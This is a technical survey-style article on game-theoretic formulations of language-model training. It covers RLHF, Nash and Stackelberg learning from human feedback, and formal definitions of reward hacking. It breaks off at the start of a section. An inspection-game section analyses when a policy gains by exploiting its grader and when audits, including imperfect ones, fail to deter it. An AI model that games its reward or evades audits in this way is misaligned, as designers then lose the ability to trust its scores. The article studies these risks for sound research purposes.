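# Stackelberg and Nash Formulations of Games Between Policies and Reward Models

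## What it means to solve a game between a policy and its grader

Late in training, most large language models learn from scores. The model writes responses to prompts, a second system scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This method comes from reinforcement learning, where the model is called the *policy*, a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to each prompt $x$. The scoring system is the *grader*. It may be a *reward model*, which gives each response a number; a *preference model*, which estimates the probability that a person would choose one response over another to the same prompt; or a *verifier*, which accepts or rejects each response, as a test suite does with code. The grader only approximates the *true objective*, which is what the designers want.

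Training raises the score in whatever way works, including ways the designers would never have chosen. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention a robot that fooled the reward model by learning to place itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. When the score rises while the true objective stagnates or falls, researchers call this reward hacking, or *reward exploitation*.

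Designers can also change the grader during training, by retraining it on the policy's latest output or having it check some responses more carefully. The policy and the grader then adapt to each other. Game theory studies this kind of interaction, and researchers have used it to describe training in several incompatible ways. In some versions, both players are policies and the grader only scores their outputs. In others, the grader is a player and moves before or after the policy. Each version has its own equilibrium, and a proof that training reaches it is only as useful as the equilibrium is desirable. For every version, it therefore matters whether a policy at equilibrium could still earn reward in ways its designers do not value.

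### The standard pipeline

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two independent papers from 2011, which inferred an objective from comparisons between behaviours instead of numerical rewards. Comparisons are useful because people struggle to write down a formula for a good answer but can usually say which of two answers is better.

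Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the version for language models. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations that people have written. Annotators then compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a reward model $r(x,y)$ to their choices. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

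$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions. Developers choose the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable by maximizing the average of $\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. In practice $r$ is often another language model, with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

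In the last stage the reward model stays frozen, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to solve

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, typically the fine-tuned model that the stage began with. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts weight on responses that the reference would rarely produce. The coefficient $\tau$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of getting better.

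So far the policy is maximizing a fixed target, which is not yet a game. It becomes a game if the score depends on a rival, as it does with a preference model, which needs a second response that another policy can supply. It also becomes a game if the grader is refitted as the policy changes, because the refitted grader is then a reply to the policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to refit it. The paper showed that the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy wrote the responses that annotators compared, even with unlimited data. A reward model fitted to an earlier policy is therefore not the one that the same procedure would produce for the current policy.

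### Best responses and equilibria

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) describes a solution concept as an account of what it means to "solve" a game. This report needs two solution concepts, Nash equilibrium and Stackelberg equilibrium, and both build on the idea of a best response.

Take two players with strategies $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and payoffs $u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ and $u_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$. A strategy may be *mixed*, meaning a set of probabilities over actions, in which case the payoffs are averages. A *best response* is a strategy that pays a player the most against a given strategy of the other player:

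$$BR_2(\sigma_1) = \arg\max_{\sigma_2} u_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone:

$$\sigma_1^* \in BR_1(\sigma_2^*) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma_2^* \in BR_2(\sigma_1^*).$$

A *Stackelberg equilibrium* gives the players different roles. A leader commits to a strategy, a follower sees the commitment and best-responds, and the leader chooses its commitment with that reply in mind:

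$$(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*) \in \arg\max_{\sigma_1,\;\sigma_2\in BR_2(\sigma_1)} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

A Nash player treats the other player's strategy as fixed, while a Stackelberg leader treats only the rule for the other player's response as fixed and can therefore influence that response through its own choice of strategy.

Conitzer requires that the leader be unable to back out of a commitment and that the follower see it before acting. An announcement alone achieves nothing if the leader would do better by breaking it, because the follower can foresee that. When the leader commits to a mixed strategy, the follower sees the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If the follower could see every draw in advance, the leader would gain nothing by randomizing. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a proposal for language models, departs from this setup by letting the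 follower see the leader's actual response.

In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that, under mild conditions, a leader who can commit to mixed strategies has equilibrium payoffs at least as high as its Nash payoffs. Conitzer explains the intuition that the leader could always commit to its Nash strategy and do no worse, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the Stackelberg and Nash strategies are the same, so the order of moves can matter only when the payoffs are not exact opposites.

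### Two meanings of "exploitable"

Game theorists already use the word "exploitable", and they do not mean reward hacking by it. *Exploitability* measures how much the players could gain by deviating. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, apply it to games in which a policy $\pi_1$ earns $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ when its responses meet those of a rival $\pi_2$ that is trying to minimize $J$. They measure the exploitability of a policy $\pi$ by its *duality gap*:

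$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\pi)=\max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1,\pi)-\min_{\pi_2}J(\pi,\pi_2).$$

The gap is zero exactly when $\pi$ is the Nash policy, and Cai and colleagues call a small gap a formal certificate of approximate alignment. That term is generous, because the gap only compares $\pi$ with rival policies under the payoff $J$. The payoff comes from a learned preference model, and the gap doesn't measure whether that model matches what the designers want.

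Reward exploitation concerns exactly that relation between the score and the true objective. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return under the grader's reward, the *proxy*, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected return under the true reward. The proxy is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

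$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy score while lowering the true objective. If no pair of policies in the set allows this, the proxy is unhackable.

The running example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when cleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would much rather have two clean rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot picks a fixed set of rooms. It becomes hackable if the robot can randomize. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen, and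 the attic nine times in ten, scores only 0.9 but is worth 1.9 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has a single uphill direction in the space of those frequencies. Unless the two directions coincide, some step raises one reward and lowers the other. The result also holds for the set of policies that score within a small margin of the best, because that set still leaves room to move in every direction. The theorem applies to a language model idealized as free to adopt any distribution over responses, so for practical purposes a frozen reward model is always hackable.

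The definition of hackability may be too demanding, as its inventors concede. It counts a behaviour with a low score and high true value as evidence of hackability, but training is unlikely to find most such behaviours. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change along the way. A hackable reward also won't necessarily be hacked. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the condition "clearly too restrictive" and propose another. They count a reward as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and as hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, one of their test cases, average speed correlates with short commutes while cars behave as human drivers do, but the correlation breaks down once an algorithm optimizes for speed. *Repairing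 Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this looser definition.

The looser definition requires only that optimization not leave the designers worse off than when they started. The stricter one describes what designers would want from an equilibrium. The test for any proposed game is therefore whether its equilibrium implies that the reward the policy faces is unhackable, which a duality gap of zero does not establish.

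### The inspection game

A two-by-two example shows how much the choice of solution can matter. Game theorists have long studied *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who has a reason to break the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists applications from arms control to fare evasion.

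In this game, the policy either does the task as intended or exploits the grader, and the grader runs either a light check or an audit. Audits catch every exploit but take resources. The grader's payoffs are those of the designers it represents.

| | Policy works honestly | Policy exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader checks cheaply** | grader 4, policy 1 | grader 0, policy 2 |
| **Grader audits** | grader 3, policy 1 | grader 1, policy 0 |

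No cell of the table is an equilibrium. If the policy works honestly under cheap checks, it can gain by exploiting. If it exploits under cheap checks, the grader gains by auditing. Under audits, the policy does better by working honestly, and the grader can then save money by returning to cheap checks. Any Nash equilibrium must therefore be mixed.

Let the grader audit with probability $p$ and the policy exploit with probability $q$. The policy gets 1 from honest work and $2(1-p) = 2-2p$ from exploiting. It will mix only if these are equal, which requires $p=\tfrac12$. The grader gets $3(1-q)+q = 3-2q$ from auditing and $4(1-q) = 4-4q$ from not auditing. These are equal when $q=\tfrac12$. So at the Nash equilibrium the grader audits half the time and the policy exploits half the time. The policy gets 1 and the grader gets $3-2\cdot\tfrac12=2$.

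Now suppose the grader commits first to an audit rate $p$. If $p$ is below one half, the policy gets more than 1 from exploiting and only 1 from honesty, so it always exploits, and the grader's side gets $p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0=p$, which is less than 0.5. If $p$ is just above one half, the policy is always honest. At $p=0.51$, for example, it gets 0.98 from exploiting and 1 from honesty, and the grader's side gets $0.51\cdot 3+0.49\cdot 4=3.49$. Raising the rate further lowers the grader's payoff. By keeping the rate just above one half, the grader can approach a payoff of 3.5, compared with the 3 it would get from auditing everything.

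The audit rate has barely moved from its Nash value, but the policy has gone from exploiting half the time to never exploiting. Von Stengel proves that in every inspection game with this structure, the inspector commits to the same inspection probability as in the Nash equilibrium, the inspectee stops violating, and only the inspector is better off. Without the commitment, the grader would respond to an honest policy by ending its audits, which would raise its payoff from 3.5 to 4, and the policy would go back to exploiting.

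The grader should audit just over half the time, rather than exactly half, because at $p=\tfrac12$ the policy is indifferent between exploiting and not exploiting. The Stackelberg formula resolves this tie in the leader's favour, a convention that makes the solution a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium, but the policy may break the tie the other way, which leaves the grader's side with 0.5 instead of 3.5. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) show in *Pure or Unstable* that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random, then with probability one the optimal commitment is unique and is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. Unstable means that the follower has another best response that hurts the leader, as the policy does here. At $p=0.51$ the tie is broken, but exploiting gives the policy only 0.02 less than not exploiting, so a policy that responds softly to incentives, as a KL-penalized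 one does, would still exploit a good deal. Auditing 60% of the time raises that difference to 0.2 and still leaves the grader's side with 3.4.

If the policy instead commits first, to exploiting with probability $q$, the grader's side expects $4-4q$ from a light check and $3-2q$ from an audit. The grader therefore uses the light check when $q$ is below one half and audits when $q$ is above. Under light checks the policy earns $(1-q)\cdot 1+q\cdot 2=1+q$, which rises with $q$, so it commits to $q=\tfrac12$, the highest value at which a light check is still optimal for the grader. The grader is then indifferent, and if it uses the light check, the policy gets 1.5 and the grader's side gets $4-4\cdot\tfrac12=2$. Exploiting 49% of the time would make the light check strictly better for the grader and lower the policy's payoff by only 0.01.

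Writers on law enforcement long dismissed this last case. *Commitment versus Flexibility* recounts their argument that an offender cannot credibly commit to an illegal act, so the offender's strategy is neither observable nor irreversible. The objection is weaker for a trained policy, because developers can freeze the policy and sample from it as often as they like before they decide how to grade it.

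The test applies to the reward the policy faces when the grader's audit rate is held fixed at each solution. When the policy leads, the grader never audits, so an exploit earns 2 while honesty earns 1, and the reward is hackable. When the grader leads with $p=0.51$, honesty earns slightly more than exploiting, so the reward ranks every mixture of the two behaviours as the designers would and passes the test. At the Nash equilibrium, $p=\tfrac12$ and both behaviours earn exactly 1. No change of policy raises this constant reward, so it is technically unhackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. But it should not count as a pass, because the policy exploits half the time and loses no reward by doing so. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would not admit a constant reward as a proxy, since a constant correlates with nothing.

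Exploitability can be lower in an outcome the designers like less. It is zero at the Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by deviating, even though half the work there is fraudulent. The cell the designers like best, honest work under light checks, has an exploitability of 1 because the policy could gain 1 by switching to fraud.

The grader's success as leader also depends on the assumption that audits never miss. Suppose an audit catches an exploit only with probability $c$, and a missed exploit gives the policy a payoff of 2 as before. The expected payoff from exploiting is then $2-2pc$, and the policy does better by being honest only if $pc$ exceeds one half. If $c$ is below one half, no audit rate is high enough, so committing first no longer stops the exploits.

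### Five ways to set up the game

Proposals for training language models differ in which parts of the game they allow to change. Two keep the preference model fixed and have policies compete against each other. Another, STA-RLHF, cited by Cai and colleagues, treats the language model as leader and the reward model as follower. The grader can also lead, as the inspector did above, or the policy can be trained for the worst reward function that remains plausible given the data.

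| Formulation | Players | Order of moves | Payoffs | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium between policies (Munos and colleagues) | Two policies | Simultaneous | Probability that the preference model favours one's own response; constant-sum | Preference model |
| One policy answers, another responds (*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*) | Two policies | Leader answers; follower sees the answer, then replies | Same comparison; constant-sum before any KL penalty | Preference model |
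| Policy leads, reward model follows | Policy and reward model | Policy first; reward model refitted in response | Policy: its score. Reward model: its fit to comparisons. General-sum | Source of the comparisons |
| Grader leads, policy follows | Grader and policy | Grader commits; policy best-responds | Grader: true objective minus cost of checking. Policy: its score. General-sum | True objective |
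| Worst plausible reward | Policy and an adversary that picks the reward | Policy first; adversary second | Policy's reward is the adversary's loss; zero-sum | Set of plausible rewards |

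## First view: find the Nash equilibrium between two policies

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the reward model with a preference model $\mathcal P(y\succ y'\mid x)$. This model estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for a prompt $x$. Developers can start with a language model prompted to say which of two answers is better, then fine-tune it on human choices. They then look for a policy whose responses have, on average, at least a 50% probability of being preferred to those of any other policy.

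### The game and its guarantee

Write $\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the win rate of policy $\pi$ against policy $\pi'$: the average of $\mathcal P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ over prompts, when $\pi$ writes $y$ and $\pi'$ writes $y'$. The goal is the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Munos and colleagues assume that the preference model is *antisymmetric*, meaning that $\mathcal P(y\succ y'\mid x)=1-\mathcal P(y'\succ y\mid x)$. If one response has a 70% chance of beating another, the other has a 30% chance of beating it, and a response ties with itself. If the first player earns $\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')$, the second earns $1-\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')$. Their payoffs always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum and von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem applies. The maximum and minimum can therefore be taken in either order, and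 the pair $(\pi^*,\pi^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium.

The policy $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against any rival. If the rival chooses second, it can copy the policy and tie, so no policy can guarantee itself more than one half. A policy that chooses second can likewise copy its rival, so it gets at least one half. By the minimax theorem, both orders give the same value, which must be one half, and $\pi^*$ guarantees that value.

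Both players in this game are policies. Because the game is symmetric, developers need to train only one model, which competes against versions of itself. The preference model determines the payoffs but is not a player, and it stays fixed while the policies adapt. At equilibrium, the policy cannot raise its win rate against $\pi^*$ by any means, legitimate or not. This guarantee covers only win rates measured by the preference model, so $\pi^*$ may still consist of responses that the designers do not value, such as flattering ones if the preference model favours flattery over accuracy.

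### Preferences that no score can express

A reward model places all responses on one scale, so it cannot represent a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A population can have such preferences even if every member ranks the responses consistently. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no two responses tie, some reward function agrees with every majority preference exactly when there is no cycle.

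They also estimated how common cycles are. With three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. With $n$ responses and at least three annotators who each choose a ranking at random, the chance of avoiding all cycles shrinks exponentially in $n$. The same holds if some responses tend to rank higher than others, as long as their advantage stays within fixed bounds. A language model can give an enormous number of responses to a prompt, so under these assumptions there is almost never a reward model that matches every majority preference. However, a cycle among bad responses does little harm to a policy that avoids those responses.

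Munos and colleagues also explain why fitted rewards depend on which responses the annotators compared. A fitted Bradley–Terry model reproduces each response's *average* win rate against the responses in the data, but it can be wrong about any particular pair. If one opponent becomes more frequent in the data, the averages change and so do the fitted rewards, unless the Bradley–Terry formula describes the preferences exactly. A preference model estimates each pair separately, so with unlimited data it learns the same probabilities however often each pair appears, although with limited data it will be less accurate on rare pairs.

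Even a perfect reward model can rank policies differently from a preference model. In an example from the same paper, three responses have rewards of 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, and a constraint forces the policy to give the first response twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two in that ratio gives an average reward of 0.73, while always giving the third gives 0.69. But people prefer the third response to the mixture 50.5% of the time. The second response's high reward raises the mixture's average, but however high that reward is, the response can't win more than 100% of its comparisons. A KL penalty can act as a similar but softer constraint, so maximizing reward and maximizing win rate can favor different policies in ordinary training too.

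### What the KL penalty changes

The version that Munos and colleagues train on charges both players for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\mathcal P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The rival's charge counts in the policy's favour, so the game is still constant-sum and its value is still one half.

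The penalty limits how far the policy drifts and also makes the equilibrium unique. Without it, there may be many equilibria. For example, if people are indifferent between all responses, every policy is an equilibrium. Suppose the penalized game had two different equilibrium policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Equilibrium strategies in a constant-sum game are interchangeable, so both would be best responses to $\pi_1$. But the win rate is linear in the policy and the KL divergence is strictly convex, so an even mixture of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ would do better against $\pi_1$ than either policy alone. This contradicts both being best responses, so there can be only one equilibrium policy.

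For a small example, suppose that people prefer A to B 80% of the time, the reference policy gives each answer half the time, and $\tau=0.1$. Without the penalty, the equilibrium policy always gives A. With it, the policy gives A 95% of the time. A rival that always gives A beats this policy 51.4% of the time, so the original guarantee no longer holds in full. What remains follows from $\mathcal P_\tau(\pi^*\succ\pi')\ge\tfrac12$:

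$$\mathcal P(\pi^*\succ\pi')\;\ge\;\tfrac12-\tau\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

The policy wins at least half the time against any rival that stays as close to the reference as it does. It may lose to rivals that move further away, and how much it loses depends on $\tau$ and the extra distance.

### How well the average user fares

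A high win rate is useful only if it reflects how much people benefit. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyzes how closely the two are connected. In its model, each user has a utility $u(y)$ between 0 and 1 for each response, and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y)-u(y')))$. The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably users pick the response they like better. Training uses the comparisons but has no access to the utilities. For each population of users, the paper compares the best average utility that any policy within a given KL distance of the reference could achieve with the average utility that the method achieves. The method's *distortion* is the largest ratio of the first to the second over all possible populations, so a distortion of 1 means that the method matches the best policy for every population.

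For Nash learning they proved that

$$\text{distortion}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

If a user choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the wrong one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34, so the Nash policy delivers at least 43% of the best achievable average utility. No method can guarantee more when each user contributes one comparison and there are many possible responses. With several comparisons per user, a method might do better by using how one person's answers relate to each other. But the same limit still applies to RLHF, Nash learning, and any other method that gives at most an equal share of the probability to a response that loses to all the others.

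The proof uses the guarantee of winning half the time. Let $U(\pi)$ be a policy's average utility and $\pi_U$ the policy that maximizes it within the allowed distance. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with $\pi_U$. The curve $\sigma$ is steepest at zero, where its slope is $L=\tfrac14$, and its average slope between 0 and $\beta$ is $\ell=(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$. Bounding the curve by straight lines with these slopes gives

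$$0\;\le\;\mathcal P(\pi^*\succ\pi_U)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\big[L\,U(\pi^*)-\ell\,U(\pi_U)\big],$$

so $U(\pi_U)/U(\pi^*)$ is at most $L/\ell$, which is the formula above.

Standard RLHF does worse. Without a KL limit, its distortion for large $\beta$ is at least about $\beta$, twice the Nash figure, and at most of order $\beta^2$. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in $\beta$ if the responses that annotators compare differ from those that the reference policy produces. Here is a small case built on the paper's construction, with $\beta=5$:

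| | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **97% of users** | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| **3% of users** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose 99% of the responses in the comparison data are c, and the rest are split equally between a and b. The reference policy almost never gives c, and the KL limit restricts the policy to choosing between a and b. Response b beats c 3.6% of the time, compared with 3.2% for a, because the few users who like b like it very much. The reward model therefore scores b above a, and RLHF trains the policy to give b, which has an average utility of 0.03. But in direct comparisons, people prefer a to b 71% of the time. A preference model captures this, so Nash learning chooses a, whose average utility is more than six times as high.

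These bounds assume enough comparisons to determine the true win rates and treat each prompt separately. The exponential gap also requires the mismatch, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be if the comparisons come from the reference policy itself.

### Nash mirror descent, step by step

A policy that always best-responds to its latest opponent can cycle indefinitely when preferences are cyclic. Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' algorithm, takes smaller steps and competes against an opponent closer to the reference policy. For a single prompt and a learning rate $\eta$, each round has three steps.

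1. Pull the current policy $\pi_t$ towards the reference to form the opponent: $\bar\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}$.
2. Compute the win rate of every response against that opponent, $\mathcal P(y\succ\bar\pi_t)$.
3. Raise the probability of responses with high win rates: $\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\bar\pi_t(y)\exp\big(\eta\,\mathcal P(y\succ\bar\pi_t)\big)$.

The last step is a *multiplicative-weights* update, which multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the payoff. In the example where 80% prefer A to B, suppose $\eta=1$ and the starting point is the reference policy, an even mixture of A and B. Against this mixture, A wins 65% of the time and B wins 35%, so the update multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.3}$ and raises its probability from 50% to 57.4%. In the second round, the first step pulls that back to 56.7% and the last step raises it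 to 63.9%. The two effects balance at the equilibrium, where A has a probability of 95%.

Munos and colleagues proved that the distance to equilibrium satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1})\le(1-\eta\tau)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)+2\eta^2.$$

Each round removes a fraction $\eta\tau$ of the remaining distance and adds an error of at most $2\eta^2$. The proof again uses the fact that the equilibrium policy gets at least one half against any opponent in the penalized game. If the learning rate falls over time as $\eta_t=2/(\tau(t+2))$, the distance after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. For $\tau=0.1$, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds.

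The bound applies to the last policy that training produces. Older methods such as fictitious play, in which each player plays the best response to the average of its opponent's past strategies, often guarantee only that the average of all the policies converges. To use that average with language models, developers would have to store and run every past version of the model.

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the practical version samples them. It draws one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, then reinforces the first according to its probability of beating the second, minus one half and minus the KL penalty. It samples from the opponent by mixing the two models' predictions one token at a time. This does not give exactly the mixture in step 1, so the convergence theorem does not cover the practical version.

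Munos and colleagues tested this approach on summarizing Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Their best variant beat an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. They caution that the comparison is not fair because the two methods used different learned models. A more telling result is that a policy trained only to beat the starting model did so 94% of the time but beat the RLHF policy just 15% of the time. Plain self-play did about as well as RLHF. The best training opponents were mixtures of the current policy and the starting model, with most of the weight on the current policy.

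### Faster training, and no training at all

Later work has mostly tried to reach the same equilibrium more quickly. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, use a look-ahead step. Let $\theta_t$ be the list of the policy's log-probabilities, up to a constant, and $\mathcal P(\cdot\succ\pi)$ the list of win rates against $\pi$. Each round makes two updates from the same starting point:

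$$\theta_{t+1/2}=(1-\eta\tau)\,\theta_t+\eta\tau\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\eta\,\mathcal P(\cdot\succ\pi_t),$$
$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\tau)\,\theta_t+\eta\tau\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\eta\,\mathcal P(\cdot\succ\pi_{t+1/2}).$$

The first update predicts where the policy is heading. The second starts again from $\theta_t$ and adjusts it using win rates against the predicted policy. Anticipating the opponent damps the circling, and the distance to equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor every round, without the $2\eta^2$ error that Nash-MD adds. Noise in the estimated win rates leaves a residual error but does not slow convergence.

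In the game without a penalty, the new method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ rounds to reach a duality gap of $\varepsilon$. Self-play preference optimization, a 2024 method, needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$, and its guarantee covers only the average policy. It applies multiplicative weights against the policy's own latest version. Many earlier methods also approximately solve an inner optimization problem in every round. Zhou and colleagues replaced that problem with single gradient steps, so that neural-network training follows the theory more closely. Their method had higher win rates than the baselines after the same number of passes over the data.

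Developers can also solve the game without training the policy. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) proposed sampling $N$ responses from an existing model and running the preference model on every pair to fill an $N\times N$ table. A linear program then finds the table's Nash equilibrium, which is a distribution over the $N$ responses, and the system draws its answer from it. This suits models that developers can query but not retrain. A second algorithm replaces the linear program with repeated multiplicative-weights updates, which are faster to compute. Both algorithms improved on the base model on three datasets and matched the win rate of fine-tuned alternatives on Reddit summaries.

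Hosseini and colleagues' main theorem bounds the duality gap under people's true preferences. For the linear-program version, the gap is at most $3\varepsilon C$ given enough samples. Here $\varepsilon$ is the preference model's typical error, and $C$ measures how thinly the base model covers the possible responses, defined as one divided by the probability of the least likely response. With only 1,000 equally likely responses, $C$ is 1,000, and because the gap can never exceed 1, the error must be below about 0.0003 for the bound to be informative. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence in the worst case, so the encouraging results must come from real problems being easier than the worst case.

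### Which responses the equilibrium uses

A response that beats every other in pairwise comparison is a *Condorcet winner*. If one exists, the equilibrium policy without a KL penalty always gives that response. Liu and colleagues proved that, barring ties, the policy must otherwise randomize over at least three responses. Condorcet winners are rare under their random-ranking assumptions. With three annotators, the probability that one exists falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of responses, and with many annotators it falls almost as fast as $1/n$.

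One argument for the Nash policy is that it preserves minority preferences, whereas an RLHF policy tends to collapse onto the highest-scoring response. In an example from Munos and colleagues with three groups of nearly equal size, a small change in the groups' shares makes the reward-maximizing policy switch entirely from one response to another, while the Nash policy adjusts its mixture slightly. The protection is limited, because if 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, that response is a Condorcet winner and the Nash policy always chooses it, whatever the other 49% prefer.

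When there is no Condorcet winner, there is still a smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside it, called the *Smith set*. A method is *Smith consistent* if its policy uses only responses from this set. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked how far developers can alter the payoffs without losing such properties. They replaced each win probability $t$ with $\Psi(t)$ for an arbitrary function $\Psi$. The game always selects a Condorcet winner, when there is one, exactly if

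$$\Psi(t)\ge\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{for } t\ge\tfrac12\quad\text{and}\quad\Psi(t)<\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{for } t<\tfrac12.$$

The payoffs can therefore distort the size of every majority as long as they preserve the winner of each pair. For functions continuous at one half, Smith consistency also requires that $\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t)=2\Psi(\tfrac12)$, which keeps the game symmetric between the players. Raw win probabilities satisfy both conditions, as do the log-odds $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$, which equal the difference between two rewards under the Bradley–Terry model.

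Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including the one in the original Nash learning paper, do not guarantee the symmetry condition (antisymmetry). For example, a model violates it by favouring whichever answer comes first in its prompt. Developers can restore antisymmetry by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the computation.

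Under a stricter standard, *preference matching*, the policy must reproduce the division of opinion. If 51% of people prefer A to B, the policy should give A 51% of the time. More generally, when the Bradley–Terry model holds, the target policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. Shi and colleagues proved that no practical payoff table makes this target the unique equilibrium in every case. They call a table practical if all ties have the same constant payoff and every other payoff is a smooth function of the ratio between two target probabilities, with no dependence on the number of possible responses. A suitable table exists if the payoffs may depend on that number, but for a language model the number is huge and unknown. A small change to the RLHF objective does achieve preference matching when the Bradley–Terry model holds, so reward-based training has an advantage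 here.

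## Second view: let one policy answer and another respond

In Nash learning, neither policy sees the other's answer. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, by Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (posted in December 2025 and presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026), has the policies take turns. A leader policy answers the prompt, then a follower policy reads that answer and writes another. A fixed preference model compares the two. The follower is trained to beat the leader's answer, and the leader is trained to write answers that score well against the follower's best reply. Users can take the leader's answer or ask for the follower's revision.

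### The objective and its solution

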